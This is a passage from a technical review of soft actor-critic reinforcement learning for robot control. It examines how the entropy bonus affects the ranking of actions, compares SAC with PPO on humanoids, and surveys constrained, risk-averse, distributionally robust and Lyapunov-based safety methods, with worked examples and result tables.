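The difference in returns is not enough to show that entropy is responsible, so Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic alongside SAC's usual soft critic, using the same data but no entropy bonus. SAC's policy still learned only from the soft critic. Comparing the two critics in the same state shows which actions rank high because of future entropy.

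In one state, the car is about to drift far off its track. The soft Q-value is high over a broad region of actions, and SAC's action, near the centre of that region, steers the car further from the track. The plain Q-value is high only in a small region, which includes PPO's action, where the car brakes and turns back. For the quadrotor, the soft Q-value is higher for actions with too little thrust to hold the drone up, while the plain Q-value is higher for actions with more thrust from the rear rotor, close to PPO's choice.

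These comparisons show the predicted mechanism in tasks that were not designed to make SAC fail. However, they cover individual states that the researchers selected, and both critics are neural networks that may be wrong where data is scarce. The plain critic also estimates the reward from taking an action and then following SAC's current policy, not the best possible reward after that action.

In one state during Hopper training, the plain critic rated a stable pose highest, but SAC followed the soft critic and leaned forward. The plain critic rated the lean lower because the current policy could not yet make good use of it. SAC later learned to use the lean to hop faster. The entropy bonus distorted the ranking of actions here too, but the distortion helped because the robot could recover from the risky lean.

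### Removing the bonus where the critics disagree

As a further test, Zhang and colleagues built a variant called SAC-AdaEnt, which decides state by state whether the policy should learn from the soft critic or the plain one. It samples several actions in a state, evaluates them with both critics, and measures how similar the two lists of values are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the policy learns from the soft critic as usual. Otherwise it learns from the plain one. The published results include the same change applied to soft Q-learning, the predecessor of SAC. The figures are mean returns with standard deviations, and higher is better:

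| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same change | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that entropy causes some of the failures, because most of the algorithm stays the same. But the improvement on the vehicle is smaller than the spread between runs. If these averages come from five seeds, as the learning curves do, the improvements on the vehicle and the quadrotor are both statistically unreliable. Soft Q-learning also still performs far worse than SAC on the quadrotor after the change, so something else must cause most of its poor performance there.

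SAC-AdaEnt removes the entropy bonus from the critic's estimate of future returns but keeps the bonus for the current action in the policy's update. In states where the critics disagree, it therefore does what SACLite, the variant that Yu and colleagues tested, does everywhere. In the two-decision problem at α = 1, this change alone is enough because the trap comes from the expected entropy of later actions. The good state's plain value is 0.99 and the bad state's is −0.99, so the exact policy goes left in 88 per cent of rollouts, compared with 42 per cent before.

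Zhang and colleagues don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. Measuring the disagreement requires knowing the Q-values across the whole action range in each state, which they call unrealistic in high dimensions. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which stays close to 1 if all the values are large and have the same sign, even when the critics rank the actions differently. For example, if the soft critic rates two actions at −100 and −101 and the plain critic reverses them, the cosine is 0.99995. The threshold therefore has to suit the scale of the values.

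### Temperature, tuning and reward design

A simpler remedy is to lower the temperature. The largest reward difference that entropy can outweigh shrinks in proportion to α and reaches zero if α decays to zero during training. At the minimum temperature of 0.018 in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, a tenfold difference in the width of useful actions changes the entropy bonus by only 0.04 units of reward per action dimension and step. But starting with a low temperature risks the early narrowing of the policy that trapped PPO in front of the wall. It may also give up some robustness, which Eysenbach and Levine found only at relatively large temperatures.

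Automatic tuning was meant to make this choice for the user. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the average return on the vehicle but lowered it on the quadrotor and Hopper, and it did not outperform PPO on the difficult tasks. One reason may be that the tuning rule controls only the average entropy and does not make the policy avoid hopeless states.

In the two-decision problem, the entropy target determines whether the trap remains. A policy that chooses uniformly among the left actions and then uniformly within the band has entropies of 0 and −1.61, which average −0.80. This is above the default target of −1, so tuning would lower α until the trap disappeared. With a target of 0, α would settle near 0.74 if both decisions counted equally, and the exact policy would still enter the bad state in two out of five rollouts.

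Engineers can also change the reward. If the penalty for the bad state in the example were 2 instead of 1, the critical temperature would rise from 0.86 to 1.29, and α = 1 would be safe. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise it from 0.86 to 8.6. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that a real legged robot trained with SAC learned poorly at a reward scale of 1, but much better and consistently across seeds at a larger scale. This fits the idea that entropy had too much weight, although changing the scale also affects how the critic learns. Ending an episode with a large penalty when the robot falls helps for the same reason as increasing the penalty in the example, and it also stops further entropy from accumulating.

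These remedies support the diagnosis by Zhang and colleagues more than they refute it. Zhang and colleagues aim to guide the choice of rewards and temperatures, and they don't claim that maximum-entropy training is unsuitable for control. Choosing these settings is difficult in practice because an engineer must first know which states are critical and how serious a mistake in them would be.

### Other reasons why SAC may lose to PPO

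Zhang and colleagues cite the popularity of PPO in robotics as a sign that the benefits of maximum entropy have not carried over to real control problems. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) still calls PPO the de facto approach for controllers that train in simulation and then run on real robots. But it gives accessibility as its reason for using PPO and states that its results should carry over to methods such as SAC. Popularity can also reflect the available software. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, note that PPO is often the only algorithm that widely used robot-learning frameworks support. This is changing. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, include SAC and TD3 alongside PPO in their library for humanoid control.

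SAC can also lose for technical reasons. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, investigated why it had lagged behind PPO in simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel. They identified three problems:

- **Action limits.** Simulators may declare a range of actions far wider than the robot needs. SAC stretches its policy over the whole range, so the robot moves erratically from the first step. Limits based on the robot's joints solve this.
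- **Time limits.** Simulators cut episodes off after a fixed time. If the software treats this as a failure, the critic learns that the future is worth nothing at that point, even when the robot is walking well.
- **Slow spread of reward information.** A standard critic looks one step ahead, so news of a stumble takes many updates to reach the actions that caused it. Sabatini and colleagues used targets that look five steps ahead.

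They also started training with a small standard deviation, 0.15 before squashing, because a value of 1 makes the first actions almost uniformly random. With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and outperformed it on two humanoids. The tests used rough simulated terrain and reward functions that other researchers had designed for PPO. SAC kept its entropy bonus and automatic tuning throughout, so most of the original gap between SAC and PPO on these tasks must have come from something other than the maximum-entropy objective, though too much randomness at the start played a part.

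Similar problems could have contributed to SAC's losses on the vehicle, quadrotor and Opencat. Learning rates are another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for SAC on the vehicle and Opencat, compared with 0.0003 and 0.0001 for PPO, whereas Sabatini and colleagues found that SAC needed a rate roughly ten times lower than PPO's to remain stable. The quadrotor comparison doesn't have this weakness, since both algorithms used 0.0003. The comparisons of SAC with SAC-AdaEnt don't depend on how PPO was set up.

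### SAC on humanoid robots

Results on humanoids give the clearest reason to doubt that entropy makes SAC unsuitable for precise control. A humanoid has many joints, falls easily, and often cannot recover once it has tipped too far. Seo and colleagues trained FastSAC, a version of SAC for parallel simulation, to make two humanoid models, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, walk over rough ground. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card and included random pushes and variations in mass and friction. In the hardest setting, a push came every one to three seconds, and PPO struggled. FastSAC policies also ran on a real G1, which completed a dance of more than two minutes.

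FastSAC's settings are consistent with the warning from Zhang and colleagues. It starts with a temperature of 0.001 and caps the pre-squashing standard deviation at 1, because a high initial temperature combined with a looser cap sometimes made training unstable. Automatic tuning still worked better than every fixed temperature that Seo and colleagues tried. The robot receives a reward for each step it stays up, and an episode ends when anything other than its feet touches the ground, so a robot that falls loses future reward and cannot collect more entropy.

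Success with SAC does not prove, however, that entropy helped. FastTD3, which has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus, learned about as fast as FastSAC. Seo and colleagues found FastSAC slightly better on several walking tasks and on the dance, and they hypothesize that better exploration is the reason. Both methods reuse old data, which could account for much of their advantage over PPO.

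*FlashSAC* supports the same conclusion. Its method performed about as well as PPO on simulated tasks with few action dimensions and clearly better on those with many, such as humanoid walking and handling objects with a robotic hand. On a real G1, it achieved stable walking after about 20 minutes of training, compared with three hours for PPO under the same reward. Climbing stairs 15 cm high took about four hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. Varying the target standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.25 made little difference to the final simulated returns, so performance did not depend on precise tuning of entropy. But FlashSAC also uses much larger networks and a more stable critic than ordinary SAC, so it is hard to attribute the gains to entropy.

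*FastDSAC* addresses the need for precision by adding weights that can shift randomness from one joint to another in each state. In the simulated basketball task, the weights for the legs, torso and right arm fell almost to zero as the robot met the ball, while the left thumb, which the task doesn't need, received up to eight times the average weight. This let the robot satisfy the entropy target without disturbing the movements that mattered. Without the weights, returns were lower and varied more between seeds on difficult tasks. Policies trained with the full method also walked on a real G1 robot and withstood moderate pushes.

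These reports contradict the suggestion that maximum-entropy methods don't work for demanding robots, but they don't refute the mechanism described by Zhang and colleagues. They mostly give average returns, training times and successful demonstrations, which are little help in estimating how often a finished controller falls. None compares soft and plain Q-values in the states that precede a fall. Sabatini and colleagues still saw more variation between seeds with SAC than with PPO, and they regard it as an open question when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

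## The view that safety needs its own objective or constraint

Under the maximum-entropy objective, a collision with a person counts as worse than a stumble only if the reward function scores it lower. Some researchers therefore think that engineers should specify what must not happen separately from the reward, and that the training algorithm should enforce those restrictions.

An engineer can add a safety penalty to the reward, as Haarnoja and colleagues did when they penalised the Minitaur for large pitch angles. But a penalty only sets how much extra reward justifies a fall. If each fall subtracts 20 units and a reckless gait adds 30 units of other reward per additional fall, the best policy falls more often. An engineer who can tolerate one fall in 20 rollouts has to find the penalty that produces that rate by trial and error, and has to search again whenever the reward is rescaled.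 With a constraint, the engineer specifies the tolerable rate and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to meet it, much as automatic tuning adjusts the temperature.

### Finding the price of a limit

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process, according to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026). At each step the environment returns a cost $c$ as well as a reward, for example 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The policy has to solve

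$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d,$$

where $J$ is the usual objective (return plus entropy, in SAC) and $d$ is the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into the unconstrained objective $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-d)$. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\right),$$

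with a step size η. The multiplier rises while the policy breaches the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Suppose a robot can use a slow gait that falls in 2 per cent of rollouts or a fast one that falls in 12 per cent and earns 1.1 more return. The limit is 0.05 falls per rollout, λ is 10 and η is 20. At this price the extra falls cost 10 × 0.10, or 1.0, so the policy prefers the fast gait. One update then gives

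$$\lambda = 10+20\,(0.12-0.05)=11.4.$$

The penalty for the extra falls is now 1.14, so the slow gait scores higher. But the slow gait is below the limit, so the next update lowers λ to 10.8, and the fast gait scores higher again. λ keeps oscillating around 11, the value at which the two gaits score equally. A smaller step size makes the swings smaller.

The best policy here uses the fast gait in 30 per cent of rollouts and the slow gait in the rest, which meets the limit exactly and earns more reward than always walking slowly. A constraint can therefore make a random policy optimal without any entropy bonus, although this policy randomises the choice of gait rather than adding noise to every joint at every step.

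A limit on average cost does little to rule out rare disasters. Suppose one controller scrapes a wall in every rollout, at a cost of 1, and another performs perfectly in 99 rollouts out of 100 but hits someone in the other, at a cost of 100. Both have an average cost of 1, so both satisfy a limit of 1, and the multiplier penalizes them equally.

### A Minitaur that learns under a tilt limit

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, added a constraint to SAC and trained a real Minitaur on flat ground, a soft mattress and doormats with crevices. Falls had been a problem in the earlier Minitaur experiments because they can break the motors, and getting the robot back on its feet took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole rollout.

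The constraint limits the tilt of the body. At each step the algorithm computes a safety margin,

$$f_s=\min\left(15^\circ-|\text{pitch}|,\ 30^\circ-|\text{roll}|\right),$$

and requires its average to be at least zero. A separate critic learns the future safety margin that follows each action, and the actor maximises the ordinary Q-value plus λ times this second value. Because the limit applies to an average, two steps with a level body can offset one step pitched at 45 degrees. The constraint therefore makes falls less likely but does not forbid them.

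Ha and colleagues also wanted the robot to train without a person carrying it back to the start. They trained a separate policy for each walking direction, and a scheduler picked whichever direction pointed towards the middle of the training area. A hand-designed controller stood the robot up after a fall.

On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human intervention, and the third needed two resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. Each run produced a forward and a backward gait in an hour and a half. The earlier experiments had needed hundreds of interventions to learn one gait. Training took 5.5 hours on the mattress and 4.5 hours on the doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute these resets largely to the smaller training areas.

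These figures reflect the scheduler and the stand-up controller more than the constraint. The paper reports manual resets for the real robot but counts falls only in simulation, where it averages over five seeds. There, SAC with the constraint learned to walk after about 40 falls, while SAC without any safety term fell more than 100 times. A fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight led to fewer falls than the constraint, but a weight a hundred times larger made the walking worse.

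In the simulation, a constraint worked no better than a good penalty, but it saved the engineer from searching for one. On a real robot, that search would involve many falls. The engineer still has to choose the two angles and the learning rate for λ.

### Required randomness and the safety margin

Ha and colleagues kept SAC's entropy target, so their algorithm has two multipliers, which can work against each other. One, α, rises when the policy is less random than the target, and the other, λ, rises when the robot tilts too far.

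Suppose a small deviation $x$ from the safest action has an expected cost of $\tfrac12 k x^2$, with $k = 20$. A policy at the default entropy target has a standard deviation of about 0.089, so its average cost is 0.079 even if its mean is the safest action. If the limit is 0.05, no policy with this much randomness in every state can meet it. The multiplier λ and α then don't settle, because λ rises and narrows the policy, and α rises and widens it again.

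SAC can often avoid this deadlock because the entropy target is an average over states, so a policy can be precise beside a staircase and more random in the middle of the room. The actor's loss encourages this because λ times the curvature of the safety cost adds to the curvature k in the formula $\sigma=\sqrt{\alpha/k}$, which narrows the policy where the cost rises steeply. But this works only if the safety critic has learned where the staircase is and there are enough states where the policy can act randomly without harm.

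Noise also means that the policy must keep its mean action further from a hard limit. If an action may exceed a threshold in at most one of 1,000 rollouts of 500 steps each, and the noise is Gaussian and independent at each step, the mean must stay 4.6 standard deviations below the threshold. At the default entropy target, that margin is 0.41, a fifth of the range from −1 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would be about 0.05.

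The noise also made exploration jerky, which can wear out the Minitaur's motors, so Ha and colleagues filtered fast changes out of the actions. But noise can also help with safety, because a safety critic can only learn which actions are dangerous from data that includes some of them, and a policy that narrows too early supplies little of that data. Ha and colleagues didn't run their constrained algorithm without the entropy term, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

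### Constraining the worst outcomes

The wall-scraping controller and the one that occasionally hits someone differ in their worst rollouts, which *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR as the expected cost over the worst share of outcomes. For the worst 5 per cent of 100 rollouts, the first controller's CVaR is 1 and the second's is 20, the average of one cost of 100 and four of zero. A CVaR limit of 5 would allow the first controller and rule out the second.

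Yang and colleagues built this measure into SAC in 2021, in an algorithm called worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Its safety critic estimates the mean $\mu_c$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the future cost, and treats the cost as Gaussian. The average over the worst share $q$ then has a closed form,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\mu_c+\frac{\phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)\right)}{q}\,\sigma_c,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) prints the formula this way. *GIN* (2022), a paper on automated driving, leaves out the inverse, which would nearly double the added margin at $q=0.1$. WCSAC holds this value, in place of the mean, below the limit, and tunes one weight for safety and another for entropy.

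The closed form has a precedent in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which computes CVaR from a critic's estimate of the distribution of returns. Its networks also take the risk level as an input, so an operator can choose after training how cautious the controller should be.

A smaller $q$ makes the algorithm more conservative. With a cost limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives:

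| Worst share of outcomes, $q$ | Standard deviations added to the mean | Highest mean cost allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 16.2 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 11.7 |

The Gaussian assumption is least accurate in the extreme tail of the cost distribution, which matters most for safety. The controller that hits someone once in 100 rollouts has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95. The formula estimates an average cost of 21.5 for the worst 5 per cent of rollouts, close to the true 20. For the worst 1 per cent, it estimates 27.5, but the true average is 100. A later version of WCSAC avoids the assumption by learning the quantiles of the cost distribution, although any critic will have been trained on few examples of an event this rare.

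Other groups' tests of WCSAC give limited support to the risk-averse settings. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, the original version struggled to get satisfactory results at $q=0.5$, while a variant of PPO with the same kind of constraint did well. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used $q=0.9$ for its comparison in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, on the grounds that this almost risk-neutral setting performed best on both reward and cost. At $q=0.9$, WCSAC adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the average cost, so it hardly differs from an ordinary constraint on that average. However, average cost is a poor measure of a method designed to prevent rare disasters. A fair test would need many rollouts so that it could count the worst ones.

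WCSAC also penalises randomness that doesn't affect an average-cost constraint. Suppose the mean cost is 10 and the environment alone gives it a standard deviation of 4. If random actions contribute an independent standard deviation of 3, the total rises to 5. The mean cost stays the same, but the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent rises from 17.0 to 18.8, so the policy would now violate a limit of 18. Each unit of entropy raises the CVaR more when the risk level is stricter.

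### Training against the worst dynamics

All these methods measure safety cost under the training dynamics. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective so that the policy maximises return plus entropy under the worst dynamics in a specified set. The engineer chooses the size of this set directly, whereas plain SAC's robust set is implicit. The method has no separate safety cost, so it prevents harm only to the extent that harm lowers the reward.

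For each state and action, the set contains every distribution over next states whose KL divergence from the training distribution $p_0$ is at most δ. Searching through all of them would be hopeless, but the worst expected value has an equivalent form that uses only $p_0$ and a single number β:

$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|p_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_p[V(s')]=\sup_{\beta\ge 0}\left\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right]-\beta\delta\right\}.$$

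The exponential gives more weight to next states with a low soft value $V$, and δ limits how far the weights can shift. Suppose a step leaves the robot standing, with a value of 10, or makes it fall, with a value of 0, and the chance of a fall in training is 5 per cent. The ordinary expected value is 9.5. With δ at 0.25, the worst distribution in the set raises the chance of a fall to 26 per cent, and the expected value drops to 7.4. This objective depends on how harmful a fall would be, as does the regulariser that Derman and colleagues derive for uncertain dynamics.

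The adversary gets this allowance again in every state, so the bad outcomes the policy plans for add up over a rollout, and a large δ makes the policy overcautious. Cui and colleagues tried several values of δ for each task and kept the one, between 0.2 and 0.75, that gave the best overall robustness. SAC has no such setting to tune, so this choice somewhat favours DR-SAC.

DR-SAC learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The formula needs several possible next states for the same state and action, but a recording contains only one, so the algorithm trains a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to produce more. Another network predicts the best β for each state and action. On a simple pendulum task, training took 260 minutes when the algorithm solved for β exactly, 4.7 minutes when it used the network, and 1.7 minutes with plain SAC.

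Cui and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested DR-SAC on five simulated tasks, each with a million recorded transitions in which 30 to 50 per cent of the actions were random. The most striking result was on LunarLander, where a craft has to land softly. When the engines lost 30 per cent of their power, DR-SAC's average reward was 9.8 times SAC's.

That ratio mostly reflects how badly SAC did. DR-SAC averaged 240 with full engine power. If it scored no more than that with weakened engines, SAC scored at most about 24, so a change of a few points in SAC's score would alter the ratio greatly. Rewards in this task can also be negative, which leaves a ratio without a clear meaning. When the engines lost 20 per cent of their power, DR-SAC still averaged 240 and every other method averaged less than 180, a substantial but much smaller gap. On HalfCheetah, with altered damping in the back leg, DR-SAC stayed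 above 6,300 while SAC dropped below 5,950, a difference of about 6 per cent.

SAC's collapse on LunarLander is still evidence that an entropy bonus doesn't guarantee robustness to weaker engines. But the test trained SAC offline, so the policy never carried out its own noisy actions or had to recover from them. Such recovery during training is one of the main reasons to expect robustness, so the result may not apply to SAC trained online, as it usually is.

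The guarantee also doesn't cover altered dynamics that can lead to a next state that was impossible in training, because the KL divergence is then infinite. In a simulator without noise, each action has exactly one next state, so the set contains only the training dynamics. Any robustness then comes from the spread of next states that the generative model produces. In theory, a change such as a longer pendulum lies outside the set, though DR-SAC still outperformed SAC by 35 per cent when the length changed by a fifth.

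Entropy can also mislead this adversary, because the adversary minimises the soft value, which includes the entropy bonus. It therefore treats a state as dangerous if the policy has to be precise there. In the two-decision problem of Zhang, Chang and Gao at α = 1, the good state has the lower soft value. An adversary choosing between the two states would push the policy towards the good one, so the worst-case objective alone does not correct the mistake.

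### Learning a function that must decrease

For many machines, safety means settling at a target and staying there. Control engineers prove this with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The height of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction is a rough example, although the full function must also include the ball's speed. If such a function exists, the system must approach its target, so engineers don't have to simulate every possible rollout to check.

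Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, train a neural network $V$ to be such a function alongside SAC's usual networks. With the constants they chose, it should satisfy two conditions, where $x$ is the deviation from the target:

$$\|x_t\|^2\le V(x_t)\le 2\|x_t\|^2,\qquad V(x_{t+1})\le 0.85\,V(x_t).$$

Together these imply that after $t$ steps the deviation is at most $\sqrt2\times0.85^{t/2}$ times its initial value, so an initial deviation of 1 would fall below 0.01 within 61 steps.

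The algorithm stores sequences of consecutive steps, usually 20, and penalises the network when it violates the conditions on those sequences. The actor's loss includes a term that favours actions after which $V$ fell quickly. The method keeps SAC's entropy bonus and default target.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues tested MSACL on six simulated tasks. They trained each algorithm with five seeds, picked the best controller and ran it from 100 starting states. The table shows the percentage of starts from which the controller came within 0.05 of its target. The last column is for MSACL with sequences of length 1. By the paper's formulas, these sequences contain no pair of steps on which to check the decrease.

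| Task | SAC | MSACL | MSACL, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 74 | 98 | 77 |
| Ducted-fan aircraft | 95 | 100 | 89 |
| Two-link arm | 67 | 100 | 60 |
| Car following a line | 85 | 99 | 64 |
| Quadrotor following a curve | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The last column suggests that the longer sequences matter, but they both make the Lyapunov terms possible and give the ordinary critic more data. If the batch size of 256 counts sequences, as the formulas imply, a sequence length of 20 supplies 5,120 transitions per update. Testing long sequences without the Lyapunov terms would have separated the two effects.

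Results also vary unevenly with the length. On the two-link arm, the success rate was 67, 64 and 71 per cent at lengths of 5, 10 and 15, then 100 per cent at 20. On the ducted fan, the recommended length of 20 gave 95 per cent, no better than SAC, and the 100 per cent in the table matches the run with a length of 10. Each figure describes the best of five controllers, so some of these jumps may come from lucky seeds. The length is one of at least eight settings that MSACL adds to SAC, including three constants in the Lyapunov conditions and two weights in the loss.

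MSACL trains a *learned* certificate, a network that tends to satisfy the conditions on the sampled states. A *verified* certificate comes with a proof that the conditions hold at every state in a region, including those that no rollout visited. MSACL has no such verification step, so the paper's claim that it "guarantees stability by design" is unsupported. The pendulum results even rule out a valid certificate for the full range of starting states, because the controller would then have succeeded from all of them, and it failed from 2 in 100. Some of those starts may have been impossible for any controller to recover from. Even where all 100 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

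When a recorded sequence fails to approach the target fast enough, the loss function trains $V$ *not* to decrease at the required rate along that sequence. This makes $V$ a useful signal for the actor because it separates good stretches from bad ones, but a low training loss can mean only that the network has correctly identified where the controller is unstable.

The entropy target is hard to reconcile with a condition that the deviation steadily decrease. The paper's theory covers deterministic systems, but the policy is random during training. Near the target state, the condition requires the deviation to shrink by about 8 per cent per step, or 0.0008 at a deviation of 0.01. If one unit of action moves the state by 0.1, noise at the default entropy target disturbs it by 0.0089 per step, eleven times as much. The policy must therefore be far less random near the target state than the average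 it has to maintain, and more random elsewhere. The quadrotor results show that this can work, at least for the best controller, which brought the deviation down to 0.01 from every starting state.

### Harm during training

A safety constraint specifies how the trained controller should behave, but the controller can violate it many times during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) therefore reports violations during training separately from the finished policy's violation rate. Its baselines include SAC and WCSAC.

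Some violations occur because the multiplier rises only in response to breaches. In the example with two gaits, suppose λ had started at 0 and each update had used 100 rollouts. Every update would add 1.4, so λ would take eight updates to pass 11, and the robot would fall about 96 times during them. Doubling the step size would halve the number of falls but make the later swings larger. Starting with a high λ avoids most of the early falls, but the robot may then learn that the safest gait is to stand still.

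WCSAC has a further source of delay. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* points out that WCSAC's multiplier responds to the critic's estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution early in training, the penalty stays too weak and the policy breaches the limit. The paper proposes basing the penalty on the costs the policy actually incurs. Those costs aren't subject to the critic's estimation errors, but a rare disaster adds nothing to them until it happens.

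Engineers can avoid real harm by training in simulation. The multiplier λ then settles at a value that keeps the simulated robot's falls within the limit. If the real floor is more slippery, a robot running the same policy will fall more often than the limit allows, and λ will not adjust because it stopped changing when training ended.

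## Whether the controller acts on sampled or mean actions

SAC trains a stochastic policy. After training, an engineer has to decide whether the controller should keep sampling its actions from that policy or use the mean action in every state. The four views rarely distinguish between these two controllers, although a change that helps one may hurt the other.

In the first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues write that it is often best to make the final policy deterministic. On the simulated robot Ant, evaluation rollouts that used the mean action generally earned higher returns than training rollouts, where the policy samples its actions. They also used the mean action when comparing SAC with other algorithms, and turned off exploration noise for DDPG and PPO but not for soft Q-learning. Part of SAC's lead over soft Q-learning, its predecessor, may therefore come from this difference in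 evaluation.

### Why the mean action is not the best action

Haarnoja and colleagues also caution that the mean action does not always give the highest return. Training adjusts the policy's mean while its actions are noisy, so the learned mean may not be the best action once the noise is removed.

Suppose an action's reward equals its value, minus a penalty of 20 if the action is above 0.5. The best single action is 0.5. A Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.089, which corresponds to SAC's default target entropy, has the highest expected reward when its mean is 0.233, three standard deviations below the threshold. The table gives the expected reward of three controllers with the threshold at 0.5, as in training, and at 0.4.

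| Controller | Edge at 0.5 | Edge at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy policy, sampled actions | 0.21 | −0.37 |
| Noisy policy, mean action | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Best single action without noise | 0.50 | −19.50 |

Switching off the noise raises the reward slightly, and the controller still keeps the margin it needed for the noise. That margin protects it when the edge moves. In this example, the controller is robust because it trained with noise, and acting with noise afterwards only uses up part of the margin.

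Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe training a controller with noise and deploying it without noise as common practice. They say random controllers are often undesirable because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. The claim that entropy makes controllers robust can still hold if the benefit comes from randomness during training and the drawback from randomness during deployment.

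Their paper analyses how much noise to use. With little noise, the training objective is close to the return of the deterministic controller that will be deployed, but learning can slow down and get stuck in a poor solution. More noise helps learning but widens the gap between the training objective and that return. If the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions changes the expected reward of a single step by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$. For eight dimensions and $\sigma = 0.089$, that is about $0.25L$. The bound is useful where the reward varies smoothly with the action, but where the reward changes sharply, $L$ is very large and the bound is too loose to help.

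The analysis applies only loosely to SAC. Montenegro and colleagues assume noise of the same fixed size in every state, whereas SAC learns a different standard deviation for each state. They also assume a limit on how quickly the logarithm of the next state's probability density changes with the action, which rules out a noise-free simulator. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to problems with a cost limit, again with the noise switched off at the end. Switching off the noise matters there because the best random policy may mix two behaviours to meet the limit exactly, as in the earlier example of the two gaits, whereas a deterministic controller that starts from the same state each time has to use only one.

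### What the robustness results assume

The guarantee for altered rewards, Theorem 4.1, assumes that the policy gives every action some probability. A controller that always takes the mean action violates this assumption. With continuous actions its entropy is minus infinity, so the guaranteed value is also minus infinity. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the mean controller, though that controller may still be robust.

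Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are harder to classify because their set-up details do not specify whether the controllers sampled their actions. In the test where an arm pushes a puck past new blocks, the caption refers to the "stochastic policy" from maximum-entropy training and the "deterministic policy" from standard training. Every episode also began in the same state, so in a simulator without noise, a controller that took the mean action would have repeated the same rollout 100 times. The plotted routes differ, so the controller must have sampled its actions.

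The varied paths in the navigation task again suggest that the controller sampled its actions. The test with worst-case rewards must also have used sampled actions, because that reward includes the log-probability of the action taken. The description of the tests with changed masses and the displaced puck is not enough to tell whether the controller used sampled or mean actions.

The same uncertainty affects a test in which an arm presses a button. According to the main text, the box holding the button moved, but according to the appendix, only its observed position shifted. The arm had learned several poses for pressing the button, and Eysenbach and Levine credit this variety for its success. If one pose fails, a controller that samples actions may try another in a later episode. A controller that uses mean actions would do so only if something else, such as a different starting position,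 caused it to.

The evidence for detours therefore concerns sampled actions. The paper doesn't compare the controller using sampled actions with the controller using mean actions in any of these tests.

### What sampling costs

At a standard deviation of 0.089, most sampled actions stay close to the mean, but a robot samples many of them. Suppose an action more than 0.3 from the mean would cause trouble. That is 3.4 standard deviations, and a Gaussian sample falls at least that far from the mean, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.00075. At 50 steps a second, with independent noise at each step, this happens about once every 27 seconds. If the robot has eight such action dimensions, at least one strays that far about every three seconds.

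The rate depends steeply on the standard deviation. The values below correspond to target entropies that different SAC variants use:

| Standard deviation | Chance per step of exceeding 0.3 | Average time between excursions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 117 days |
| 0.089 | 0.00075 | 27 seconds |
| 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.1 seconds |

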